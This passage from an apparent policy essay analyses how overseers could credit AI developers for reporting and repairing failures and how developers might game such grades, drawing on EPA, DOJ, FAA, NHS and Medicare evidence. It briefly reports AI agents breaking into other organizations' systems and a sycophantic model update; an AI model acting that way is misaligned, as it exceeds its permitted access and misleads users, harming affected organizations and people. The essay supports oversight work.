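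A developer can call almost any failure unavoidable afterwards, but ordinary precautions would have prevented many of the failures of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. Anthropic itself listed checks that could have kept its models away from real organizations' systems.

If an overseer gave credit only for failures that reasonable precautions would not have prevented, a careless developer would gain nothing by reporting, and the public particularly needs to hear about careless failures. The economic case for a discount also doesn't depend on whether the developer could have avoided the failure. It is therefore better to treat the first premise as a reason not to demand a perfect record than as a condition for credit.

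### Whether a good response predicts safety

Repairing failures and preventing them are different skills. A developer with poor testing might have an excellent emergency team because the team gets constant practice. The best evidence on whether the two skills go together comes from pollution control.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. EPA divides a civil penalty into one part for the gravity of the violation and another that takes back what the company gained by not complying. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part, although EPA can still collect the gain. The conditions include reporting the violation within 21 days of discovering it, correcting it, usually within 60 days, and preventing it from recurring. A company that did not find the violation through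 a systematic audit but meets the other eight conditions gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part.

The 21 days start when any employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so a company can't gain time by being slow to pass warnings to its managers. From 1995 to 2020, more than 10,000 companies and other organizations reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA (2021).

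Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether facilities that reported violations under this policy were safer afterwards. Their sample of 19,986 facilities included 688 that had reported. They matched each one with non-reporting facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They followed the facilities for up to five years after the report. For facilities that had to publish data on toxic chemicals, Toffel and Short also counted accidental releases, such as those from ruptured tanks.

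| Facilities that reported | Accidental releases, compared with matched facilities | Inspections, compared with matched facilities |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Poor record | 7% fewer, which could be chance | No detectable change |

A clean record meant no violations or enforcement actions in the year of the report or the two years before it. Facilities had averaged 1.7 accidental releases a year, and the overall improvement was about one fewer release every three years.

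Companies chose whether to report, so those that did may have differed in ways the matching missed, perhaps because they had just hired better managers. That would seriously weaken a claim that reporting makes a factory safer, but a grader only needs reporting to predict safety. It did so for facilities with clean records, but the evidence for those with poor records is too weak to justify trusting them more. In the published article, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude more broadly that the companies that reported improved their compliance and environmental performance.

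Most of the violations that companies reported were also minor. In *Big field, small potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared them with violations that EPA found through normal enforcement. The self-reported violations more often involved reporting requirements and less often involved emissions. A factory that promptly corrects a late form shows little about how it would handle a chemical leak. Similarly, OpenAI's thorough investigation of its models' habit of mentioning goblins is only weak evidence of how well it would respond to an agent breaking into another company's systems.

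### Whether punishment discourages looking

A company can usually audit itself more cheaply than a regulator can, but it may fear that the regulator will use the results against it. This fear has some basis, since a former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a self-report as a "red flag". One inspector they spoke to would have been more suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another would have been less suspicious. On average, though, inspectors visited the reporting facilities less often afterwards.

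An overseer could instead require developers to look for failures and punish those that don't. This can work for obvious events such as car crashes. It is much harder to prove that a developer should have noticed one bad run among the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. For failures that appear only in a developer's logs, the overseer depends on the developer's willingness to look.

American states have tried different ways to encourage companies to audit themselves. Some grant "privilege", which keeps a company's audit documents out of court, and some grant immunity from penalties for violations that the company reports. Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege tended to reduce pollution, apparently because more companies audited themselves. Sweeping immunity increased pollution, because companies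 had less reason to prevent violations. States choose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of this result, but it suggests that the kind of protection matters.

Privilege would be awkward for AI because graders need a developer's records to judge its repairs. An overseer could get some of the same benefit by reading a developer's internal searches but promising not to base fines on them, as long as the developer reports and fixes what it finds.

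### A discount that leaves prevention alone

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that cutting the penalty for failures a company reports needn't make it less careful, because a company that hides a failure doesn't expect to pay the full penalty anyway.

Suppose a regulator catches 20% of hidden failures and fines the company $50 million for each one it catches. A company that hides a failure then pays $10 million on average. If the regulator instead fines a company $10 million for a failure it reports, the company loses nothing on average by reporting. The failure still costs it $10 million, so it has as much reason to prevent failures as before.

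The regulator saves money too, because it only has to inspect companies that haven't reported failures. If it inspects 20% of 1,000 companies, it makes 200 inspections. If 300 of them report failures, it inspects only 20% of the other 700, or 140. An AI overseer would save less, since it would still have to check that the reported repairs worked.

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds repair to this model. A silent company cleans up only if the regulator catches it, while one that reports always cleans up. Suppose the repair costs 4. The average cost of silence is then:

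20% × (50 + 4) = 10.8

A company that reports a failure pays 4 for the repair, so the regulator can fine it up to 6.8 before silence becomes cheaper. With a fine of 6.8, the failure costs the company 10.8 whether or not it reports, so it has as much reason to prevent failures as before. But it now repairs every failure instead of one in five. If each unrepaired failure would do another 30 of harm, reporting prevents 2,400 of harm per 100 failures and adds 320 in repair costs.

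The 86% discount, from a fine of 50 to 6.8, reflects only the company's chance of avoiding a fine by staying silent. The discount may look far too lenient, but it should shrink as that chance falls.

| Chance of catching a hidden failure | Average cost of silence | Highest fine at which reporting still pays | Discount from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | None, because repair alone costs 4 | – |
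| 20% | 10.8 | 6.8 | 86% |
| 50% | 27 | 23 | 54% |
| 95% | 51.3 | 47.3 | 5% |

Kaplow and Shavell draw the same conclusion about criminals. The reduction for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small once they have built a case. They think actual reductions are often too small to persuade people to report their crimes.

A discount for repair can also be so large that it weakens prevention. Suppose the developer in the example could have prevented the failure for 8. It would have been willing to spend that to avoid a cost of 10.8. But if the regulator waives the whole fine, the failure costs only the 4 for repair, so the developer saves money by letting it happen. This fits what Guerrero and Innes found about sweeping immunity.

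However, *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) gives a reason to set the fine slightly below 6.8, which is that a company has to pay for the audits that reveal its violations. Suppose a developer expects one failure a year, and searching its logs costs 2 a year whether or not it finds anything. It will search only if the fine for a reported failure is 4.8 or less. With a fine of 4.8, the failure costs the developer 8.8 including the repair, so it would still spend 8 on prevention but no longer 10. The lower fine reduces prevention a little but lets the overseer find out about more failures.

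A report may also help other developers, which is another reason to reduce the penalty. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began the search that revealed break-ins by its own models.

### Where the result breaks

#### Harm that cannot be undone

The gain in Innes's model comes from the harm a repair prevents. If a coding agent deletes a customer's only copy of her work, a repair can protect other customers but doesn't help her. An overseer that reduced the penalty for her loss would give credit for harm the repair didn't prevent.

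EPA's policy gives no discount for violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure* reports fewer than 12 refusals on these grounds among the roughly 28,000 facilities. One involved a release that forced people nearby to evacuate, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Serious violations may have been more common than this suggests, since companies that had committed them knew they were ineligible and may not have applied.

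Rewarding a developer for reporting irreversible harm can still make sense when nobody else knows about it. If an agent copies patients' records from a hospital, the developer can't undo the copying, but it can tell the patients so that they can watch for fraud. An overseer should therefore credit reporting separately from repair. When the harm is obvious, such as a death in a car crash, the developer deserves little credit for reporting it either. The discount in the table is only 5% when the chance of getting caught is 95%.

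#### Developers that cannot pay

A regulator can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a small developer has only 25. Silence costs it at most 5 on average (20% of 25), and the repair costs 4, so any fine above 1 would make silence cheaper. The developer expects to lose about 5 whether its failure does 30 of harm or 30,000, which is far too little to make it careful about the larger harm. The discount neither causes nor solves this problem. The regulator would have to act before release, for example by requiring the developer to carry insurance or pass certain tests.

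#### Failures that reporting would not reveal

A developer can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal about 58 days before the company found out, so a lower penalty couldn't have led it to report this any sooner. Lower penalties for reporting may also give a developer an excuse not to look, since it can say it would have reported anything it knew about. The overseer therefore also has to judge how hard the developer searched.

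Other developers know about a failure but expect that outsiders won't find it. In the example, if the chance of getting caught is below about 7%, silence costs less than the repair alone, so the developer would stay silent even if there were no fine for reporting. Outside audits and protection for employees who report failures would help by raising that chance.

Developers also repair some failures without telling anyone. A company that hid the failure in the example but fixed it would pay 4 for the repair plus an average of 10 in fines, or 14 in total, which is 3.2 more than if it hid the failure and didn't fix it. But if the repair brought in more than 3.2 by keeping customers happy, the company would make it anyway. Reporting would then produce no extra repairs, and the regulator could charge up to 10 instead of 6.8 for a reported failure. Behavior in a coding assistant that annoys its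 users is probably a failure of this kind, so the developer needs less of a reward for fixing it.

#### Gains from shipping early

Suppose a developer earns an extra 15 by skipping a month of tests and launching before a competitor, but skipping the tests causes the failure. After paying 10.8, the developer is still 4.2 better off. Good repair doesn't take away that gain, and the more careful competitor may have lost customers permanently.

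EPA addresses this by reserving the right to collect the gain separately. Its interim policy (EPA, 1995) also said that it would not let polluters gain an economic advantage. But taking the whole gain from developers that report may discourage them from reporting. In the example, a developer that reported would pay the gain of 15 on top of its 10.8, or 25.8 in total. If it stayed silent, it would pay only 13.8 on average, even if the regulator also took the gain from developers it caught.

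A better solution is to raise the fine for hiding the failure. At a fine of 71, staying silent costs a developer 15 on average. The regulator can then charge 11 to a developer that reports the failure, which comes to 15 with the repair. The developer therefore gains nothing by staying silent. Doubling the chance of catching hidden failures to 40% would have a larger effect without raising the fine, because silence would then cost 21.6 on average.

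### How prosecutors and aviation regulators give credit

On 10 March 2026, the US Department of Justice adopted a single policy for nearly all corporate crime except antitrust cases. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) explains that prosecutors will decline to charge a company that fully discloses its misconduct, fully cooperates, and promptly repairs the problem, if there are no aggravating factors. A company that narrowly misses these conditions gets a reduced fine, but the reduction is smaller than before. Prosecutors will also look more broadly at whether a company is a repeat offender, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

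A company must both disclose its misconduct and fix it to earn this guarantee, so one that fixes it quietly doesn't qualify. Dropping the charges is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's formula would normally allow, unless the company was very unlikely to be caught.

These policies also depend on companies expecting a serious penalty if they stay silent. *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) reports that in December 2025 an EPA official told enforcement staff to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement. If companies conclude that they now risk less by staying silent, EPA's penalty discount will probably attract fewer reports.

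The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is more lenient about honest mistakes. Under its Compliance Program, which began in 2015, it usually doesn't fine an airline or pilot for an unintentional violation if they cooperate and fix the problem, for example through retraining or a new procedure. It reserves fines and revoking licenses mainly for those who break rules deliberately or recklessly, or who don't fix the problem. The FAA hopes people will report more problems if they don't fear punishment.

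Critics questioned the agency's cooperative approach after two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had left too much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees, and that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. For example, Boeing had learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of the new planes. It planned to fix the alert in a later software update and told the FAA only after the first crash. Boeing maintained that the planes could fly safely without the alert.

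Boeing hadn't reported the fault, so the crashes don't show that leniency toward honest reporters fails. The FAA had also relied on manufacturers' employees for decades before 2015. But a regulator that offers leniency in exchange for candor needs a way to find out when a company isn't candid, and the FAA depended heavily on Boeing for its information.

The FAA had also given Boeing credit for repairs it had only promised. In a December 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed to improve its compliance with safety rules, while the FAA held further penalties in reserve. The FAA collected $5.4 million of these in February 2021, more than five years later, because Boeing had not met all of its obligations. The missed obligations may have had nothing to do with the crashes. An AI overseer could hold back part of a penalty in the same way, but should set an early date to check whether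 the developer has kept its promise.

### Which AI failures can earn credit

A developer can fairly earn substantial credit for repairing an AI failure if outsiders would probably have missed the failure, the developer reported it promptly, and the repair stopped harm that would otherwise have continued. The developer should get no credit for harm it can't undo, for money it made by skipping precautions, or for repairing a failure it had already claimed to have fixed. Similarly, the EPA normally refuses to reduce the penalty if the same or a closely related violation occurred at the same facility within the past three years.

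Applied to real cases, these rules give quite different results for telling and for repair.

| Failure | Credit for telling | Credit for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models accessed real organizations' systems during tests | High, because Anthropic found the incidents in its own records and told those affected | Partial, because newer models still took harmful actions in simulations |
| OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal | Some, because OpenAI found the incident itself but took about 26 days to tell Australia | None yet, because investigators were still checking what the agent did |
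| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Little, because Hugging Face had already announced an attack and contacted the FBI | Some for the later shutdown, but none for the first repair, which failed |
| Claude Code lost track of its reasoning | Little, because users had already complained | Little, because Anthropic needed to fix it to keep its customers |
| Someone changed Grok's instructions without approval in May 2025 | None, because the results were public | None, because the same kind of failure had happened in February |

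Under EPA's standard, OpenAI would have missed the 21-day deadline for reporting the Medicare incident. A strict deadline can be counterproductive if developers gain nothing by reporting late. An overseer could instead reduce the credit with each day of delay, so that reporting on day 26 is still better for the developer than never reporting.

An overseer may need to divide the penalty for a single failure. Suppose the painkiller chatbot's wrong answer injures one child before the developer finds the fault, warns other parents and retrains the model. The developer should get credit for protecting the other children but still pay in full for the injury. If it skipped a test of children's doses to launch sooner, it should also lose what it gained from the earlier launch.

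For the most severe failures, such as an AI system helping someone release a deadly virus, almost all of the harm would be irreversible and no developer could pay for it. Overseers should still encourage developers to report such a failure immediately, because an early warning could save lives. But reducing the fine for good repair would not make up for releasing a system without adequate safeguards, so overseers have to check them before release.

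## How developers could game the grades

Once a grade affects a developer's fines, contracts or reputation, the developer has a reason to raise it, whether by repairing failures better or by changing what the grader sees. A company can game the grade without anyone intending to cheat, because managers tend to put people on the work that counts toward it and neglect the rest.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the worker in the model takes attention away from the others.

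Suppose a developer has five engineers who contain failures and five who look for their causes. The first group takes an average of ten hours to contain a failure, and the second finds 50 causes a year. A grader then starts publishing containment times but can't judge whether anyone found a cause, so the developer moves four engineers from the second group to the first. The average containment time falls to six hours and the grade improves, but the developer now finds only ten causes a year, so 40 failures that it would have stopped for good can return.

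The harder it is to measure the neglected work, the weaker the reward for the measured work should be. In the extreme case, the employer should pay a fixed wage and ignore even a perfectly good measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for remodeling a home seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder paid for speed might neglect the details, which are hard to write into a contract. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

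Grading may still be worthwhile, because the fixed wage works in the model only because the worker is willing to do some good work without a bonus, and some developers might not be. A reward for fast corrective action may also encourage investigation, since finding the cause of a failure usually makes a lasting fix quicker to write. A reward for fast containment is riskier because containment and investigation compete for the same engineers. Under the model, it can also help to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people. A developer could have a separate team of investigators whose pay doesn't depend on speed, although the developer could still cut that team's budget.

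To meet a target, people may neglect more important work that the target doesn't measure. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a major English hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. According to evidence the paper cites from a parliamentary inquiry, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

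### Making repairs look fast

That hospital was part of a much larger system of deadlines. From 2001, the British government published a star rating for each English health care organization, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor results were more likely to lose their jobs. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours.

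Some hospitals started the clock late by keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The patients waited just as long, and the ambulances couldn't answer other calls. An AI developer could similarly leave complaints in a general inbox and record a failure as "detected" only when an engineer already had a likely fix.

A grader can prevent this by using a start date that somebody else sets, as Google's Project Zero does when it announces its reports of security flaws. But this works only for failures that outsiders find, and it also starts the clock on reports that turn out to be wrong. The developer needs some way to get wrong reports dismissed, and it could abuse that too.

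A developer can also shorten its recorded fix time by filtering out the reported question and marking the failure as fixed. English hospitals had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and Bevan and Hood describe staff putting trolleys in hallways and calling them "beds". Timing containment and corrective action separately makes this harder, but the developer still decides when to call something a corrective action.

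Random audits of closed cases would help. Suppose a developer closes 200 cases in a year, 20 of them with only a filter. Auditors who check 30 cases at random have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If each check takes two working days, auditing one developer takes 60, and the auditors need access to its records. They also have to distinguish cheating from carelessness. When Britain's Audit Commission made spot checks at 41 hospital organizations in 2002, it found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting at only three.

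The easiest way for a developer to improve its average repair time is to add easy cases. A developer with one failure that took 60 days to fix has a mean repair time of 60 days. If it also records nine trivial faults and fixes each in a day, the mean falls to 6.9 days. Measuring the share of failures fixed within a set period avoids many of the mean's other problems, but not this one. In this example, the share fixed within 30 days rises from 0% to 90%.

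The grader therefore has to compare repair times only among failures of similar severity, and the developer shouldn't decide which failures are severe. When English ambulance services classified their own emergency calls, the proportion rated life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% between services. Differences between their patients are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A third party could rate AI failures instead, but this would take time and money, and the experts who rated incidents for MIT's tracker often disagreed. Categories based on plain facts would be cheaper and harder to dispute.

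Developers could also alter their records to make late fixes appear on time. A study of English ambulance services found that a third of them had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In the suspicious records, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, instead of declining gradually as expected. A grader could look for the same pattern. Suppose the deadline for a fix is 30 days, and a developer closes 12 failures on days 26 to 30 but only one on days 31 to 35. If each of the 13 cases were equally likely to close in either period, at least 12 would close by the deadline only about once in 600 times.

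Such a spike is a reason to audit the records, but it isn't proof of cheating. Engineers may have worked harder as the deadline approached. They may also have abandoned failures that had already missed the deadline, since fixing those would no longer improve the grade. Several deadlines, perhaps at 7, 30 and 90 days, would give them a reason to keep working on late failures, though each deadline also gives them another chance to adjust the dates.

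The English targets still seem to have done some good. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't have the star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%. Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of England's improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. Nicholas Timmins had no doubt that waits fell "sharply and steadily", according to an account of Bevan's research from Bevan's university, LSE.

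Patients' reports suggest the official figures were too favorable. In 2004–05, hospitals recorded that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said so. Patients may misremember their waits, but 19 points is a large gap. An overseer of AI developers could survey business customers about when a failure stopped affecting them. Such surveys are fairly cheap, although customers can't say when a failure ended if they never noticed it.

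### Naming a convenient cause

If a grader rewards developers for finding causes and proving they removed them, developers will tend to name narrow causes, because their removal is easiest to prove. The developer of the painkiller chatbot could blame one badly written leaflet, delete it, and show that the original question now gets the right answer. The other leaflets that omit the patient's age would remain.

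Tests on hidden variants can expose this, but the variants are hard to keep hidden because a developer that runs its own chatbot can record every question the grader asks. The grader would have to send its questions through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with other requests, and write new questions for the next test. This costs more than reusing a standard test, and it makes results harder to compare from year to year because the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones.

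A developer could instead blame somebody else. It might say, perhaps truthfully, that a supplier provided the faulty leaflets. But the developer chose the supplier and released the chatbot without testing children's doses. A grader could require every report to name at least one cause that the developer controlled. But a developer with a truly external problem, such as a power failure at another company, may then have to invent a fault.

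Scoring developers on their stated confidence doesn't solve this either. The Brier score rewards a developer for stating its real confidence, but not for saying anything useful. A developer could score almost perfectly by claiming to be 99% sure that "something in training" caused the failure. Before scoring confidence, the grader has to use technical judgment to decide how specific an explanation must be.

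### Making a returning failure disappear

The closest precedent for grading developers on whether failures recur is the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010. Under it, Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of going home. The cuts began in October 2012 with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and can now reach 3% of a hospital's Medicare payments. A patient who returns may not have been treated well the first time, just as a failure that recurs may not have been fixed properly, but patients also return for reasons that hospitals can't control.

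Readmissions for the three conditions fell after Congress created the program, but much of the fall came from changes in how hospitals recorded patients. Hospitals increasingly treated people in "observation stays", which often take place in ordinary wards but which hospitals bill as outpatient care. The commentary *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* explains that Medicare counts a readmission only if the hospital billed both the original stay and the return as inpatient care.

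*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) recalculated readmission rates for almost nine million hospitalizations. Under Medicare's definition, readmissions for the three targeted conditions had fallen by 1.48 percentage points by the years after penalties began. With observation stays included, they had fallen by only 0.66 points, while readmissions for conditions the program didn't target had fallen by 0.76 points, so the program no longer appeared to have had an effect.

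Medicare also adjusts readmission rates for how ill each hospital's patients are. If a hospital records more diagnoses, its patients seem more likely to return, so the same number of readmissions gives it a better adjusted rate. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), found that around January 2011 a new electronic claims form let hospitals list up to 25 diagnoses, up from nine or ten. When they ignored the extra diagnoses, the acceleration in the decline in readmission rates was 48% smaller. Sabbatini and colleagues limited their analysis to the first nine diagnoses, so the new form can't explain the effect they found.

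Most of this probably wasn't deliberate cheating by hospitals. Ody and colleagues attribute the extra diagnoses to the form. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, found that observation stays had grown almost as fast for conditions the program didn't penalize. Billing a stay as observation can cut a hospital's payment by more than 75%, so doing this systematically would cost a hospital more than it saved in penalties. Wright and colleagues think that hospitals were more likely trying to avoid separate audits of short inpatient stays, and that medical advances also contributed. Sabbatini was also an author of this study, so the two papers are compatible. The growth of observation stays still distorted the measure, even though the penalties were not the main cause of that growth.

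Researchers disagree about whether the penalties changed hospitals' behavior. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals with more and less to lose from the penalties and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' response to them. Better care explained about half of the fall, and hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively explained the rest. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that most earlier methods were unreliable. They tested whether readmissions changed around the point where the penalty starts to rise and found little effect.

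Ziedan and Kaestner also give a good reason to expect a weak response, which is that hospitals often can't tell which readmissions they could prevent. They cite evidence that 53% of hospitals received a penalty in every one of the program's first five years. A hospital that expects a penalty whatever it does has little reason to improve. A developer might react similarly if its recurrence grade depended mostly on how many people used its product.

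#### Patients who could not return

A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted, so a hospital's readmission rate can improve because its care got worse. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) looked for this effect over ten years, divided into four equal periods. Before the program, the share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of leaving the hospital rose by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. It rose by 0.49 points after the program was announced and by another 0.52 after penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster, and in both cases the increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted. Deaths after heart attacks did not increase.

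In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) studied monthly trends in much the same population and found no evidence of harm. Deaths after heart failure had been rising since 2007, before the program existed. The rise sped up after the announcement, from 0.004 to 0.010 points a month, but chance could explain the difference. The two studies are therefore closer on heart failure than their conclusions suggest. They conflict more clearly on pneumonia, where Khera and colleagues found that deaths stopped rising for a while after the announcement.

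Wadhera and colleagues also found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, and Gupta found that heart attack deaths fell. The evidence that the penalties killed patients is therefore weak, though it's still possible that they did. Medicare could not have investigated this from readmissions alone. A grader should likewise pair each measure with one that would get worse if a developer gamed it. For example, it could pair recurrence with the total harm from similar failures, whatever the developer calls them. This requires collecting more data, and developers can still neglect whatever neither measure covers.

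#### Relabeling failures and retiring models

An AI developer could report a returning failure as new, which would move it into another category. If the painkiller chatbot again recommends the wrong dose for a child, the developer might call this a "translation error" because the parent wrote in Spanish. This is harder to do if there is an agreement, made before the failure returns, on what the developer has promised to fix. An outside reviewer could also match new reports to old ones without seeing the developer's labels. The reviewer will sometimes group unrelated failures, so the developer needs a right of appeal.

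The hospital studies suggest that a grader should also watch for changes in record-keeping that aren't meant to game the grades. If a developer introduces a new incident form with twice as many categories, fewer failures will seem to match an earlier failure. The grader could classify a sample of cases under both forms for a year before trusting the new rate of repeat failures.

A loophole can remain open for years after it becomes widely known. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025) report in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* that the program's penalties still did not count patients who returned for observation or to the emergency department. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, has adopted a measure of excess days in acute care for diabetes patients, but the measure belongs to a separate reporting program.

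A developer can also avoid being graded on its fixes by retiring the model early. If a grader checks whether failures return to the same model within six months, a developer that replaces each model after five months will never have a fix old enough to count. The grader can prevent this by holding the developer to every old promise on the next model and running the old tests on it. Some tests will need rewriting because the new model does different things. The grader also shouldn't penalize retirement itself, since withdrawing a model is sometimes the best fix.

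### Publishing a lot about very little

If an overseer rewards openness by the number of reports or how detailed they are, a developer can publish 40 pages on a harmless quirk and two paragraphs on a data breach without saying anything false. It could also file more reports than the overseer can read. If a developer files 500 reports, ten of them about serious failures, and the overseer has time to read only 50 picked at random, it will read, on average, one of those ten.

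The overseer could have a third party sort the reports by severity and then read all the serious ones. It could also ask the same short list of questions about every serious failure, so that a longer report doesn't earn a better grade. But a developer can answer every question truthfully and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about. So the reviewers need time to ask follow-up questions, and they may need access to secrets that the developer has good reason to protect.

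### Avoiding hard failures and planting easy ones

A developer can improve all its repair grades by not looking for failures that would be hard to fix. It could build excellent monitors for crashes, which its engineers can fix in an afternoon, and none for subtle deception, which might take months to fix. Medicine may have a similar problem. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that publishing surgeons' death rates made some reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from surgery.

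Requiring developers to search a certain number of transcripts won't stop them from gaming the grades, because they can choose transcripts that are unlikely to contain anything difficult. It would be better for outsiders to choose some of the searches and to plant test failures that the developer's monitors ought to catch. Planted failures are hard to design because they have to be realistic without endangering users. The outsiders also need enough access to plant them.

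Visits are expensive, but they can reveal things that records don't. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where staff almost always give visiting inspectors a useful tip.

A developer could also create faults in order to fix them. It might release a small bug on Monday, repair it on Tuesday, and get credit for a fast and thorough response. A grader would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary mistake, but it can remove the benefit by adding up penalties instead of averaging marks. Suppose a developer gets one penalty point for each day after the first that a failure remains unfixed. A 60-day repair adds 59 points and nine one-day repairs add none, so creating easy bugs to fix doesn't improve the total. However, a developer that finds more hard failures gets more penalty points, which again discourages it from looking.

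### Whether failure counts are harder to game

Developers can game a repair grade in more ways than a failure count. Both depend on how hard the developer looks for failures and what it reports, but a repair grade also depends on dates, explanations and judgments about whether two failures are the same. However, some tricks that improve one measure make the other worse.

| What the developer does | Failure count | Repair grade based on averages |
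|---|---|---|
| Records trivial faults and fixes them quickly | Looks worse | Looks better |
| Splits one easy failure into several | Looks worse | Looks better |
| Records only serious failures | Looks better | Usually looks worse, because they take longer to fix |
| Reports a returning failure as new | No change | Looks better |
| Stops looking for failures that are hard to fix | Looks better | Looks better |

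Publishing both measures would therefore discourage a developer from padding its record with easy cases, but it wouldn't keep the developer looking for hard ones. Outside searches can catch some of the failures it misses, but no known method stops a developer from avoiding a failure by never building the internal monitors needed to reveal it. Nor does any known method stop employees from discussing a suspicion aloud without writing it down, so that no clock starts. For events that a developer can't hide, such as car crashes, a count is much harder to game than a repair grade, because the developer can exaggerate how well it responded.

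A grader also can't reliably catch someone who knows exactly what triggers an investigation. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think if Shipman had known the threshold for an investigation, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. They recommend leaving some uncertainty about when and how inspectors will check, and publishing the details afterwards. A grader of AI developers could announce that it will audit closed cases without saying which ones. The uncertainty makes it harder for honest developers to prepare, and can seem unfair if a large fine depends on the result.

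Most organizations may not game their grades much. In the English studies, investigators found signs of gaming at 7% to 33% of the organizations they examined. But Bevan and Hood warn that honest organizations can learn to cheat when they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. If an AI developer reports every hard failure and then ranks below a competitor that reports none, it may not report them all the following year.

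The overseer may also prefer not to discover gaming. Bevan and Hood point out that a government that has promised shorter waits benefits from good figures whether or not they are true, and that nobody was systematically checking the English data. An agency that claims credit for making AI developers safer would have the same conflict of interest. A separate body could audit the grades, but it would need its own inspectors, its own access to developers' records, and a budget that the agency doesn't control.

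## Combining the measures into one grade

An overseer that has marked a developer's repairs for speed, cause, recurrence and honesty must then combine those marks and decide how much weight to give them relative to the number and severity of the failures. Existing laws and indices offer some material for this but no settled method.

### What the law asks about repairs

Several laws and codes require developers to report serious incidents, and some also ask about the repair. The most detailed is Commitment 9 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Future of Life Institute summarized in the previous edition of its index. Signatories must send the authorities a report covering the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Signatories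 must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The regular updates avoid a weakness of the Cyber Resilience Act, under which a manufacturer with no fix has no deadline for its next report.

The laws have similar deadlines. As Sidhu and colleagues describe them, Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied its definition to critical harm, meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage.

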